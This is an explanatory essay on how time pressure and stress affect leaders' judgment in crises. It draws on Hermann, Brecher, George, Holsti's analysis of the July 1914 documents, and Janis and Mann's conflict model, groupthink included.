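# How time pressure and stress affect leaders' judgment in a crisis

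## What do crisis, stress and cognitive rigidity mean?

Research on crisis decision-making covers how leaders judge events and choose a course of action when the stakes are high and time is short. Political scientists and psychologists built most of the theory between the 1960s and the 1980s, with the Cold War in mind. Ole Holsti studied the diplomatic documents of July 1914. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described how people behave when a hard choice frightens them. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, brought this work together for a volume on the medical implications of nuclear war. These researchers all worried that fear and short deadlines impair judgment when a state most needs it.

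George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, noted that every confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union had so far ended without fighting between their forces. He found this only partly reassuring, because more accurate missiles based closer to their targets were cutting warning time on both sides, and leaders who knew the rules of crisis management might still fail to apply them under stress.

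Testing that worry requires clear definitions, because people use "crisis" and "stress" loosely, often to mean both an event and the reaction to it.

### Two definitions of crisis

In 1969, Charles Hermann complained that "crisis" had only a vague common meaning, and that this was one reason why studies of individual crises did not add up to general knowledge. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, he defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change the choice in front of them, and takes them by surprise. He hypothesized that leaders decide differently when all three conditions hold than when only one or two do.

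Hermann pictured threat, time and awareness as the three dimensions of a cube, with crisis at the corner where threat is high, time is short and the event is a surprise. The American decision to defend South Korea in 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lie close to that corner. The Berlin blockade of 1948 does not, because it was threatening and urgent but not much of a surprise. Soviet restrictions on traffic had begun in January, and by early April General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on June 24, he called for one to start the next day. Hermann calls such decisions "reflexive". Because a plan already exists, leaders decide faster than they would in a crisis and give the alternatives little thought. The Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in June 1961 was also threatening, but it allowed six months and followed months of public boasting by Khrushchev.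 It led to long arguments inside the American government and among the allies. Historians routinely call it a crisis, but it does not meet Hermann's definition.

Michael Brecher of McGill University started the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project in 1975 to catalogue military crises since the end of the First World War. He needed a definition that would fit weak states as well as superpowers, in every region. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) define a foreign policy crisis by what a state's highest decision-makers perceive after some change at home or abroad. They must perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability that the state will become involved in military hostilities. This definition drops surprise, replaces short time with finite time, and adds the likelihood of war.

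In a 1980 paper with Robert Mason, Hermann himself no longer treated surprise as a necessary condition of a crisis, according to *Crises in World Politics* (1982), an early article from the ICB Project. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had put the danger of war at the center of their definition and left out time.

The choice matters because it determines which cases count as evidence. *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014) classified 77 cases, from the Exxon Valdez oil spill to NATO's Kosovo crisis, by how policymakers saw the triggering event. In only 15 cases were policymakers surprised by the event and also thought they had little time. In 39, they had anticipated it and thought they had extended time. Another selection of cases might well give different proportions, but a theory of sudden, hurried decisions does not cover everything called a crisis.

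Brecher's definition includes crises that leaders saw coming, and crises inside a war, such as the one Japan faced after the atomic bombing of August 1945. It excludes a currency collapse or an industrial accident, however urgent, unless leaders also expect fighting. The project's founders acknowledged that political, economic and cultural crises exist but chose not to study them, which let them cover more cases of the kind they did study. Brecher (2018), in *A Century of Crisis and Conflict in the International System*, counts 476 international crises and 1,052 foreign policy crises. The second figure is larger because one international crisis can involve several states. The ICB Project's *Project Info* page gives 2021 as the latest year of data collection, and lists the effects of stress on leaders' choices among the questions the project aims to answer.

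Both definitions describe a crisis as a situation in which decision-makers believe that basic values are under threat and that they have limited time to respond. This shared definition is enough for most purposes, though researchers still disagree about whether a crisis must also surprise decision-makers or make war likely.

### Clock time and perceived time

Time pressure here means the perception that a decision is due before anyone can properly consider it. It depends on how much time leaders need as well as on the deadline. In a 1979 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*, Brecher gave the example of a government with 48 hours to resolve a problem. It will feel little time pressure if it needs only 24 hours, but a great deal if it needs 96.

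The decision window runs from the moment leaders learn of an event to the last moment at which a response would still serve its purpose. In October 1962, American officials believed that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were operational, any attempt to remove them might provoke a launch. President Kennedy proclaimed the blockade a week after his first meeting on the missiles. In June 1950, President Truman decided to send ground troops to Korea less than five days after his first meeting on the crisis there. Hermann cites some evidence that the difference felt larger to the participants than it was. He places both decisions near the short end of his time scale, though he notes that detecting a ballistic missile attack already launched could leave even less time than Truman had.

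How much time leaders think they have also depends on what else they perceive. Brecher expected threat, time pressure and the apparent likelihood of war to reinforce one another, so that leaders who see a graver threat also feel they have less time. Uncertainty about the adversary adds to the pressure. If Brecher is right, historians will seldom be able to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of danger. A minister's memory of having had no time, for example, may partly reflect his fear.

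### From the event to the choice

The same distinction applies to stress. For George, acute stress is the anxiety or fear that people feel when they perceive a severe threat to something they value. It is a response, and the event that causes it in one person may leave another calm. Yates, Klatzky and Young, in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, take a similar view and add that people perceive a threat when they doubt that their resources will meet the demands on them. A problem that daunts a tired person in the evening may look easy after a night's sleep. A surgical attendant who does not notice that the heart monitor has failed feels no stress, although the patient is in great danger.

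Time pressure and stress can therefore occur separately. Yates and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which students learned to predict a number from the heights of two bars, and half of them then had to answer within six seconds. The deadline made them weight the two cues more unevenly. They had little to lose beyond some pride, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of haste and hardly involved fear.

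George described the path from event to decision as a sequence. Leaders perceive an event as a threat to their values, which may include national interests, their party's fortunes, the respect of others or their own sense of worth. This perception arouses anxiety or fear. How leaders cope with that feeling, which may be rooted deep in personality or learned, affects how well they search for information and weigh the options before choosing. In this account, fear affects the decision through coping, so two equally frightened leaders may perform very differently. Janis and Mann supplied the best-known list of coping patterns. Brecher's model is similar but uses "coping" more broadly, to include the search for information, consultation, the choice of a decision-making group and the weighing of alternatives. George would call much of this information processing.

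A leader who first reacts badly to a crisis may still handle it well afterward. When Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he impulsively blamed his Republican opponents at home, and only then settled down to deal with the problem. George thinks such reactions can be useful, because denial or blame can give a shaken person time to recover. In his account, a short decision window may raise the leader's stress and may also close before the leader has recovered from the first shock.

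Some leaders did not recover quickly. George mentions Stalin's temporary depression after the German invasion of 1941 and the near collapse of the British prime minister Anthony Eden after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. A senior Kennedy administration official told George in 1984 that two important advisers, whom the official did not name, had become passive during the missile crisis and that colleagues had taken over their duties. Eden broke down after a failure, as did Nehru in 1962 and Nasser in 1967, so their cases are better evidence about the effects of defeat than about deciding against a deadline. Israel's chief of staff Yitzhak Rabin, who stepped aside for a time before the war of 1967, may have had nicotine poisoning, so stress may not have been the cause. George thought visible collapse was the lesser problem, because other people can see it and step in. He worried more about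 leaders who keep working and look well enough while their judgment deteriorates.

### The inverted U

Psychologists commonly describe the relation between stress and performance as an inverted U, in which people become more alert and perform better as stress rises from a low level, but perform worse once it passes a threshold. On this view, a moderate threat in a crisis should make leaders search harder and listen better, and only a severe or prolonged one should impair them.

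George accepted the general pattern but thought it had limited practical value. The shape of the curve differs from person to person. One person's threshold varies with the task and, even on the same task, with the circumstances of the day. Leaders also work in groups, whose composition, norms and management alter the curve. Nobody can therefore use it to predict how a particular president will perform on a particular night.

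George notes that the case studies from Brecher's project had no direct measure of how much stress each policymaker felt, which made it hard to tell moderate stress from acute. Without such a measure, the inverted U fits almost any result, because good decisions can be attributed to moderate stress and bad ones to stress above the threshold. Researchers can test the claim only if they establish the level of stress independently of the quality of the decision.

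Laboratories can control conditions far better, but they mostly produce milder stress. Ethics rules forbid researchers from seriously frightening people, and informed consent removes much of the surprise. Yates and colleagues write that nobody can yet say whether findings from mild stressors hold for extreme ones. The typical subject is also a student working alone on a fairly simple task, whereas a head of government has long experience and a staff.

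### What acute stress does to judgment

With these reservations, George summarized the harmful effects that researchers had reported for complex decisions, in four groups.

| Group of effects | What happens to decision-makers |
|---|---|
| Impaired attention and perception | They miss important aspects of the situation and overlook conflicts between the values at stake. They see fewer alternatives, and fall back on solutions that worked before, whether or not these suit the case. |
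| Increased cognitive rigidity | They improvise less, think more in stereotypes and resist information that challenges their beliefs. Ambiguity becomes hard to bear, so they stop searching and decide too early. |
| Shortened and narrowed perspective | They pay less attention to long-term consequences and to side effects. |
| Shifting the burden to the opponent | They believe that their own options are very limited and that the opponent could still prevent disaster. |

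The last group is the least obvious and perhaps the most dangerous between two armed states. A government that thinks it has no choice will wait for its rival to back down, and if the rival thinks the same, neither will back down. George noted that Holsti had found many of these effects among European leaders in 1914, but in his summary George does not report how large the effects were or how much stress it takes to produce any of them.

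Cognitive rigidity, broadly defined as holding to existing beliefs and familiar solutions when the evidence calls for revising them, spans the first two groups. It need not come from fear. Hermann expected leaders in a crisis to rely on analogies that only partly fit and on their earlier opinion of the other side simply because they have had no time to gather anything better. Rivalry between departments can also keep good options from being considered. A narrow or stubborn decision therefore does not prove that leaders were stressed, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a government lacks information, for example, calmer advisers will do little to help.

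Stress may even make an organization less rigid. George reports that departments under outside pressure often search more widely and drop some of their usual procedures, though perhaps not when time is very short. Officials are then more likely to apply a contingency plan unchanged to a situation it does not fit.

This literature suggests three testable claims, two of which fit clearly into George's table. The first is that leaders under acute stress or a short deadline consider fewer options during option search, the work of finding and comparing courses of action. The second is that leaders in these conditions hold more firmly to what they already believe, which researchers can check by looking at what they do with contrary information.

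The remaining claim is that hurried or frightened leaders treat an ambiguous event as the most dangerous thing it could be (a worst-case reading). The table has no entry for this claim. Stereotyped thinking and impatience with ambiguity make it plausible. Hermann's point about earlier opinions does too, but only where those opinions are hostile. By the same reasoning, a leader who has long trusted the source of an alarming signal might take the signal too lightly. Hermann expected crisis decisions to err towards under-reaction as well as over-reaction.

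## What did Holsti find in the documents of July 1914?

In the two decades after the First World War, the powers that had fought it argued over who had caused it and published much of their secret correspondence from the summer of 1914. Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965) used these collections to test whether stress had changed how leaders saw time, their options and their adversaries.

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and in early July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary. On July 23, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of the terms, but Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28 and shelled Belgrade the next day. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilization on July 30. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and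 on France on August 3, and its invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war on August 4.

Many leaders took weeks to see the danger. Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, doubted that Austria would do anything serious. Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, went to bed one night feeling that the crisis might pass. As late as July 28, Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that Vienna had won a great moral victory and that every reason for war had gone. Holsti could therefore compare a long, fairly calm period with a single week of severe crisis.

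### From documents to numbers

The documents came from Austria-Hungary, Germany, Britain, France and Russia. None came from Serbia, which received the first ultimatum. Using a method called content analysis, coders followed fixed rules to record each statement of a given kind, such as a remark that time was running out. Agreement between coders was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another team applying the same rules would probably have reached similar counts, though this does not establish that the counts measure stress.

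Holsti's Stanford group had already divided the crisis into twelve periods, each with about the same volume of documents, so the early periods are long and the last ones short. For most of his hypotheses, Holsti compared the periods from June 27 to July 28 with those from July 29 to August 4, using the Mann-Whitney test, which requires only ranked data.

To test whether time became more salient later in the crisis, Holsti ranked the periods by how often leaders treated it as an important factor, using adjusted counts. He then compared every late period with every early one and counted the pairs in which the late period scored lower, contrary to the hypothesis. The lower this count, called U, the less likely such a difference would be by chance. With seven early periods and five late ones, for example, there would be 35 pairs, and U would be 0 if every late period outranked every early one.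 A random ranking would produce that result once in 792 times.

The test assumes that the periods are independent, but an official who worries about time on July 30 will probably still worry on July 31, so twelve periods from one crisis carry less information than twelve independent observations would. The test also cannot identify a cause, because stress and the number of armies on the move both rose in the last week, and either could explain a low U.

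### Time and the immediate future

Holsti expected that as stress rose, leaders would treat time as increasingly important and would think more about the immediate future than the distant one. The documents supported this. On July 29, for example, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the Germans that Britain would stay out if neither Germany nor France became involved, but that if British interests required intervention, Britain would have to decide very rapidly and act at once. Three days later, Churchill asked the Cabinet to let him call out the naval reserves. It refused, but he went back to the Admiralty and called them out anyway, knowing that he had no legal authority.

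Some of the anxiety about time concerned years rather than hours. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Hoyos thought the monarchy's position was getting worse with time. The chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, said that war in 1908 or 1909 would have been a game with open cards, that the odds had still been good in 1912 and 1913, and that now it was a sheer gamble. A leader who believes this has a reason to fight soon even if he has all month to think. This differs from the pressure of a near deadline, but a count of references to time may combine the two. The difference matters because a longer deadline might help a hurried minister but would only worry one who expected his country to be weaker next year.

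### Necessity at home, freedom abroad

Holsti also compared how leaders described the options of their own country, their allies and their adversaries. Leaders described their own actions as forced on them but thought their adversaries were free to choose. According to one document in the German collection, Austria-Hungary had no choice but to enforce its demands on Serbia, unless it was willing to give up its standing as a great power. Yet the Kaiser thought Britain could calm the situation at once by warning Russia and France that it would not help them. Grey wrote that mediation was ready to begin if Germany would only "press the button". Leaders thought their allies had less choice than their adversaries. According to a document in the British collection, France did not want the war but had to join it because of its alliance with Russia.

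The pattern is clearest in the last messages between Wilhelm II and his cousin Tsar Nicholas II. In his first telegram, Nicholas warned that he would presumably be forced to take measures that would lead to a European war. Wilhelm noted that Nicholas was taking the responsibility on himself by doing so, and that "then I must mobilize too". He later told Nicholas that he, Wilhelm, would not be to blame for the coming disaster, and that Nicholas could still avert it. Each man described his own next step as forced on him by the other. George later listed shifting the burden to the opponent in this way among the effects of acute stress.

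Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a related distortion by examining how British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents reported or paraphrased each side's statements in 1914. Reports of the other side's statements exaggerated the language of power, and reports of their own side's statements toned it down. As the crisis went on, this gap widened and the general sense of threat grew. This is useful support for Holsti because researchers can check a paraphrase against the original statement. They can't check a minister's claim that he has no choice in the same way, and that claim may simply be true.

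The political scientist Levy concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems. In his view, leaders had only a little room to maneuver, and the constraints on them tightened as the crisis went on. If he is right, even an unstressed observer reading the same telegrams would have counted fewer options in the last week than in the first.

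### Mobilization plans with no partial version

The army plans were the clearest of these constraints. Russia first tried to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, which might have kept Germany out of the conflict. The Russian generals rejected this because they had no plan for a partial mobilization. According to General Dobrorolski, staff officers had worked out the whole mobilization in advance, and once the government had chosen the moment there was "no going back".

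Germany's Schlieffen plan was just as rigid. It put most of the army in the west to defeat France first. At the last minute the Kaiser wanted to attack only in the east. This shattered Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who answered that nobody could improvise an army of a million men and that departing from the plan would turn the army into a rabble without supplies.

Holsti cites the mobilization plans as one reason why leaders saw only a single alternative. The plans complicate his argument, because staff officers had written them in peacetime, with years to do it. Leaders lacked the option of a partial mobilization because nobody had prepared one, not because they were under stress in July. Stress may still have mattered when someone had to decide whether a partial mobilization was impossible, as Moltke said, or merely disorderly and dangerous. The Kaiser could not easily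 judge this in one evening.

Some leaders also closed off options because they knew that someone might still choose differently. After Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, helped pressure the Tsar into ordering general mobilization, he telephoned the chief of staff and told him that he could now give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. Conrad ordered mobilization a day ahead of schedule in case the Austrian emperor had second thoughts. When the German government belatedly tried to restrain Vienna, Moltke undermined the effort by sending his own telegram urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia at once.

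The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was among those still looking for another course. On July 30 he urged Vienna to accept mediation, warning that it would bear an uncommonly heavy responsibility if it refused. Leaders within a single government held more than one view of what remained possible in the last week, which a count for "Germany" cannot show.

### More messages through more channels

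Holsti expected stress to overload the channels through which governments communicated, and leaders to turn to improvised ones. The Stanford group divided its documents into periods of equal volume, and these grew shorter as war approached because more documents survive from each day. This suggests that traffic rose. Part of the rise may come from the editors, who had reason to print more from the final days, but the ministries were certainly busy. To compare the ministries, researchers had to adjust for some languages needing more words than others to express the same idea.

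Overload was harder to establish. Holsti acknowledged that his hypothesis required a numerical definition of overload, and he discussed the problem but did not solve it. Without a threshold, a rise in messages could mean that officials had more than they could handle or that they were better informed than before. He drew on James G. Miller's work on what happens to people who receive more information than they can process. He also compared one of his hypotheses with the political scientist Harold Lasswell's prediction that style "grows terse" once people recognize a crisis as serious.

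The telegrams between the two monarchs were an unusual channel because they bypassed the ambassadors and foreign ministers who would normally have drafted and explained such messages. A direct line can save hours, but it can also carry a loosely worded threat straight to the person most likely to take offense.

### The capacity to delay a response

During the Cold War, strategists hoped that forces able to survive a first strike would let leaders wait before responding. Holsti asked whether this ability to wait would have changed the outcome in 1914, and said that one could only speculate. He thought it was clear, though, that no power in 1914 could strike a rapid blow that would cripple an adversary's ability to retaliate, so in that respect every government could safely wait. But in the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could strike such a blow and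 intended to.

The Baltic fleet shows how such a belief could form. When the Tsar approved his ministers' plan on July 25 to mobilize several military districts and the Black Sea fleet, he added "and Baltic" in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that this would be a hostile act toward Germany. The Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy. Yet when Bethmann Hollweg asked the Kaiser to leave the German fleet in Norwegian waters, Wilhelm refused. He wrote that five Russian torpedo-boat flotillas could reach the Belts, the straits leading out of the Baltic, within sixteen hours and close them. He cited Port Arthur, where Japan had surprised the Russian fleet ten years earlier. Wilhelm thus believed he had only sixteen hours to act, because of a threat that Holsti considered weak.

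Holsti concluded that the ability to delay is perhaps necessary but not sufficient. It helps only if leaders expect to gain more from waiting than from acting at once, and believe that the adversary does too. A government that prefers to wait may still move first because it thinks its rival will not wait. If the rival reasons the same way, both will rush even though neither wants to.

The argument fits the naval episode better than it fits the mobilizations on land. A German general whose plan was to beat France before Russia was ready really did lose time with each day that Russia mobilized and Germany did not, whatever he believed about Russian intentions. Reassurance about the Tsar's motives would not have been enough without a different plan.

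### Belief, bargaining or excuse

Holsti's evidence is what leaders wrote, and a leader may write that he has no choice for several reasons. He may believe it. He may be bargaining, because a government that seems unable to stop leaves its rival with the last chance to avoid war. The strategist Thomas Schelling had described this tactic in 1960, and Holsti noted that the exchange between the Kaiser and the Tsar looks like a real case of it. The leader may also be trying to justify himself to future historians.

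Holsti acknowledged that political or strategic motives were particularly likely to shape documents meant for wide circulation. But the most private papers, which circulated only inside each group of decision-makers, gave much the same results as the whole set. He cited the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams and the minutes of Sir Eyre Crowe at the British Foreign Office as examples. He also argued that the behavior of the military leaders in St. Petersburg and Berlin proved that neither the Tsar nor the Kaiser was merely bluffing.

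The private documents make it unlikely that leaders said they had no choice mainly to persuade foreigners. They are less useful against the charge that leaders were justifying themselves, because the Kaiser's officials read his marginal notes and people also make excuses to themselves. Holsti's second reply is weaker. The generals' actions show that the threats to mobilize were real, but the generals and Sazonov had pressed a hesitant Tsar into the decision. Their resolve is therefore poor evidence of what Nicholas believed when he wrote that he would be forced to act.

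### Stress or deliberate choice

A more basic objection draws on the sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti himself cited. Abel argued in 1941 that governments decide to fight only after carefully weighing their chances, far in advance of the first shots, and that emotional tension never brings on the decision. If he is right about 1914, the frantic language of the last week came too late to have caused the decision for war.

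The historian Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, makes a similar case from later research. He rejects the view, made famous by the British politician David Lloyd George, that the nations slid into a war nobody wanted. In each country a small group, usually five to ten people, made the decision knowing the risks. The German group suffered from doubts, fears and incompetence, but in Herwig's judgment it chose war after a full analysis, convinced that Germany's position would worsen with time and that only war would keep it a great power. Treaties did not compel these choices either. Germany had no obligation to help Austria-Hungary in its move against Serbia, and Italy, a member of the same alliance, declared itself neutral.

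Italy is hard to explain with any theory that the crisis itself left leaders without options, although it was under much less threat than Russia or Germany. Herwig's account also creates a difficulty for Abel. Nicholas and Wilhelm both refused war in the middle of the crisis, and people around them then had to talk them into it, which would have been unnecessary if the decision had been made far in advance. Herwig says that weak nerves and misjudged intentions helped shape the outcome. He disputes that the war was an accident, but leaders can choose deliberately while they are frightened.

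German leaders' expectations about the war also suggest that they were not calmly weighing their chances. An earlier study that Holsti cites found that they were fully aware they could not win a war on two fronts. Herwig would answer that they cared more about prestige than the odds. On August 4 the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, remarked that it had still been beautiful, even if Germany went under. His remark seems to reflect his values more than stress.

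Austria-Hungary resolved to punish Serbia, and Germany promised its support, in the first half of the crisis, when stress was low by Holsti's own comparison, so stress in the last week cannot explain those decisions. Russia's general mobilization, Britain's entry into the war and the Kaiser's brief attempt to turn the army around all came in the last week. Holsti's findings are much more relevant to these later choices, which decided how far the war would spread, than to the decision to start it.

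Dutch cabinet minutes from October 1914 provide a contrast. On September 28, Germany attacked Antwerp, whose access to the sea ran through Dutch waters. The Dutch cabinet met in secret on October 1 and 3 to decide what to do. In *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, Gallhofer and Saris (1979) coded the minutes and drew a decision tree for each minister. The cabinet discussed keeping strict neutrality, asking the Germans what they intended for Antwerp, or telling them that the river would be open to the British on request. Every minister considered at least one option besides neutrality, though some feared that their country might end up as a German vassal.

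The comparison is imperfect, because the Netherlands was not yet facing an ultimatum and minutes record a debate, whereas officials mostly use telegrams to defend a position. The ministers' reasoning was also crude in places. They foresaw only a few outcomes for each option and, with one exception, called them good or bad without ranking them. Still, the Dutch government managed to discuss three courses of action while under threat and with days to decide.

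### What the measure of stress can bear

All these comparisons depend on knowing how much stress the leaders felt. By George's definition, a minister could live through a dangerous week without being under stress. When Holsti compared the last week with the earlier ones, he inferred the level of stress from the course of events. But a man like Falkenhayn may have found the last week exhilarating, and others may have felt the most stress in early July, when they knew what Vienna was planning and their colleagues abroad did not.

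In *Crisis, escalation, war*, Holsti (1972) used two experiments to test the validity of the measurements. One compared the hostility that leaders perceived with financial indicators, including stock and bond prices, the flow of gold, wheat futures and exchange rates. Because investors had money at stake and no reason to please a foreign ministry, agreement between markets and documents is good evidence that the documents reflected real danger, but much weaker evidence about the state of mind of the people who wrote them. The other experiment examined differences in how individuals defined the same situation, which averages for a whole government hide.

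In a review of the book, Latouche (1972) doubted that anyone could understand a crisis by studying only how it unfolds and how individual leaders react. Holsti had left out imperialism, class conflict and the wider struggle for power. Latouche expected some readers to complain that the statistics only confirmed what everyone already knew, for example that leaders under stress communicate badly and misuse historical analogies. He still thought the book worth reading because Holsti had given these commonplaces a firmer basis and shown their limits.

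The remaining weakness is that 1914 is a single case, which researchers chose because it ended in disaster. A reader who knows the ending can easily mistake ordinary diplomatic haste for an effect of stress. Holsti knew of the problem and had begun to apply similar methods to the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war. He also thought the usual scientific standard might be too strict for this subject. If the pattern of 1914 appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but governments with nuclear weapons would still have reason to worry.

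## How do Janis and Mann explain poor decisions under pressure?

Holsti's counts can show that leaders saw fewer options as war approached in 1914, but not why Moltke insisted on his plan while Bethmann Hollweg, in the same government and the same week, was still pressing for mediation. Janis and Mann offered a way to explain such differences in their 1977 book *Decision Making*, arguing that how people cope with a frightening choice depends on what they believe about the risks, the chance of finding a good solution and the time left to find one.

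They called this account the conflict model and drew it mainly from research on how people react to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and serious illness. *Emergency Decision Making* (1977), their article on disaster warnings, describes the same five patterns of behavior. Tait (1986) explained the model in detail in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* before testing it on business executives.

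The conflict is within one person, who is drawn toward a course of action but also wants to reject it. Janis and Mann expected this conflict to be more stressful when the person expects to sacrifice more goals or more important ones. When a new threat appears, stress also depends on how committed the person is to the present course. For example, a president who has publicly promised never to negotiate should find an offer of talks more stressful than one who has promised nothing. George added that weighing several values with no common scale can itself be stressful.

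### Four questions and five patterns

In Janis and Mann's model, a person who receives a warning considers four questions in order. The first clear "no" determines the person's coping pattern. A "maybe" counts as a "yes", so someone who only suspects danger still moves on to the next question.

| Question | Pattern if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I do not change course? | Unconflicted adherence |
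| Are the risks serious if I do change? | Unconflicted change |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | Defensive avoidance |
| Is there enough time to search for it and think it over? | Hypervigilance |

A person who can answer "yes" to all four questions becomes vigilant.

In unconflicted adherence, people carry on as before without considering alternatives. In unconflicted change, they adopt the most obvious new course without examining it or the alternatives. Both patterns involve little stress because people see at least one option as safe.

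In defensive avoidance, people escape a choice in which every option looks bad by putting the decision off, passing it to someone else, or bolstering the least objectionable option, which means exaggerating its advantages and playing down its drawbacks. In hypervigilance, they become very anxious, look only briefly at the obvious options and seize the first that seems to offer a way out. In vigilance, they search thoroughly and then evaluate carefully what they find. Vigilance requires some stress, since a person who sees no danger has no reason to search, but the stress stays moderate because the person expects to find a solution in time.

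Janis and Mann's theory gives a mechanism for the inverted U, in which decision quality rises and then falls as stress increases. It also lets researchers check what the leader believed about the risks, the chance of finding a better option and the time available, as well as the quality of the decision.

### One night with different answers

Suppose aides wake a prime minister at two in the morning to tell her the national power grid is failing. The government has so far treated the failure as a technical fault and left it to the engineers, but the aides suspect a rival state is responsible. They propose disabling part of that state's grid and want her answer within the hour.

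Suppose a grid operator assures a leader during a night-time blackout that power will return by dawn and that nothing else is at risk. She sees no serious danger in leaving the matter to the engineers, so she goes back to bed, a response Janis and Mann call unconflicted adherence. Her decision may be right, but she made it without asking how the operator knows when power will return or that nothing else is at risk.

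If the operator says instead that hospitals will soon run out of fuel for their generators, the present course looks dangerous. If the defense minister then tells the leader that the rival will never discover who disabled its grid, changing course looks safe. She approves the attack without asking what else she could do, a pattern Janis and Mann call unconflicted change.

Now suppose she realizes that the rival would discover it and might retaliate. Both courses look dangerous, and her advisers tell her they have no other ideas and no further evidence is coming. With no hope of anything better, she resorts to defensive avoidance. She may order another report to put off the decision, tell the defense minister to use his judgment, or approve the attack and persuade herself that the rival is bound to back down.

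Janis and Mann's term for the next pattern is hypervigilance, in which the prime minister regains hope of finding a better option but believes she has too little time to look for it. Suppose an engineer thinks the logs may show whether the failure began with an intrusion, and the foreign minister could call a contact in the rival's government. The prime minister believes she must answer by three o'clock, which leaves no time to check the logs or make the call. She telephones several ministers, cuts each of them off and changes her mind twice. When someone says that an attack would at least stop the damage, she orders it.

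Finally, suppose she asks why the reply is due by three and learns that her press office wants a statement before the morning news. The danger is the same, but she now believes she has time. She responds with what Janis and Mann would call vigilance. She has the logs examined, makes the call, asks how to supply the hospitals regardless of who caused the failure, and considers what the rival would do after an attack.

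### The seven criteria of vigilance

Janis and Mann defined vigilance by what people do before they choose. Within the limits of their ability, vigilant decision-makers:

1. look at a wide range of possible courses of action;
2. consider all the objectives and values that the choice affects;
3. weigh what they know about the costs, risks and benefits of each course;
4. search hard for new information that bears on the options;
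5. take account of new information and expert judgment, even when these count against the course they first preferred;
6. reexamine the consequences of every known option, including those they had rejected, before the final choice;
7. plan in detail how to carry out the decision, and what to do if the known risks materialize.

The criteria cover two of the claims about stress. Option search falls mainly under the first and fourth, and cognitive rigidity is a failure to meet the fifth. None of them covers the tendency to assume the worst. A hypervigilant prime minister might conclude too quickly that the rival has attacked her country, but she might just as easily accept the engineers' first reassurance if that seemed the quickest way out.

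Janis and Mann suggested scoring each criterion from zero to ten, since people can search well and still plan badly. They claimed only that a decision that meets the criteria is more likely to achieve its aims and satisfy the person who made it. People can therefore use the criteria to judge a decision without knowing how it turned out. Janis, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth later used similar criteria to rate how American presidents had handled international crises.

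A decision-maker cannot fully meet every criterion. As Tait points out, Janis and Mann did not explain how someone with a fixed amount of time should divide it among the criteria, or when further effort on one becomes harmful. A prime minister who keeps reexamining an option that everyone has rejected uses up time she needs for planning.

### Believing that time is short

When a leader sees serious risks on every side but still hopes for a way out, believing that time is short is enough to produce hypervigilance, even if the belief is false. In the example, the decision window was the same before and after the prime minister asked about the deadline. An aide's unexplained "within the hour" can therefore do as much harm as a real deadline.

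A leader who wrongly thinks she has until noon may stay calm, search carefully and reply too late to be useful. Janis and Mann's model describes how well a leader searches, not whether she finishes in time.

The third and fourth questions are hard to separate. In Tait's summary of the model, hypervigilant people begin to lose hope of finding a solution in time, whereas those in defensive avoidance have lost hope of finding a good one at all. A leader who says "there is nothing else we can do" could mean either. When Wilhelm and Nicholas each left it to the other to prevent war, they were passing on responsibility, which resembles defensive avoidance, but they were also in a great hurry. The difference matters because more time helps a leader who thinks a solution exists but does little for one who has stopped looking.

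### Groupthink

Leaders usually face such choices with a small circle of advisers, and the whole group can share a fear and a way of coping with it. Janis described one shared way of coping, groupthink, in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). It occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. In Janis's best-known example, the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, President Kennedy's advisers approved a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba, although some of them privately doubted it would work.

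Janis and Mann treated groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance. When members see no better option than the one their leader favors, they relieve their anxiety by assuring one another that it is sound. This bolstering is easier in a group because each member can point to the others' confidence.

Groupthink and hypervigilance can both lead a group to choose among too few options, but the groups behave differently. Members of a hypervigilant group are agitated, interrupt one another, chase every new report and may reverse themselves within minutes. A group affected by groupthink is calm and sure of itself, and it may stay that way for weeks. Giving a hypervigilant group another day might restore its judgment, but a group affected by groupthink would probably spend that day confirming what it had already decided, unless someone also made it acceptable to disagree.

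### A simpler account of deadlines

Fear may not be necessary to explain hasty decisions. The psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed in 1978 that people choose a method of deciding by weighing the value of a correct answer against the time and effort needed to reach it. A short deadline rules out the most demanding methods, so people use a quicker one. In one of the experiments that Tait reviews, business students had either five or 45 minutes to analyze a case. Those with five minutes were much more likely to say they would have preferred a different, more complex method, and they were less confident of their answers. They seem to have knowingly settled for a simpler method because they were short of time.

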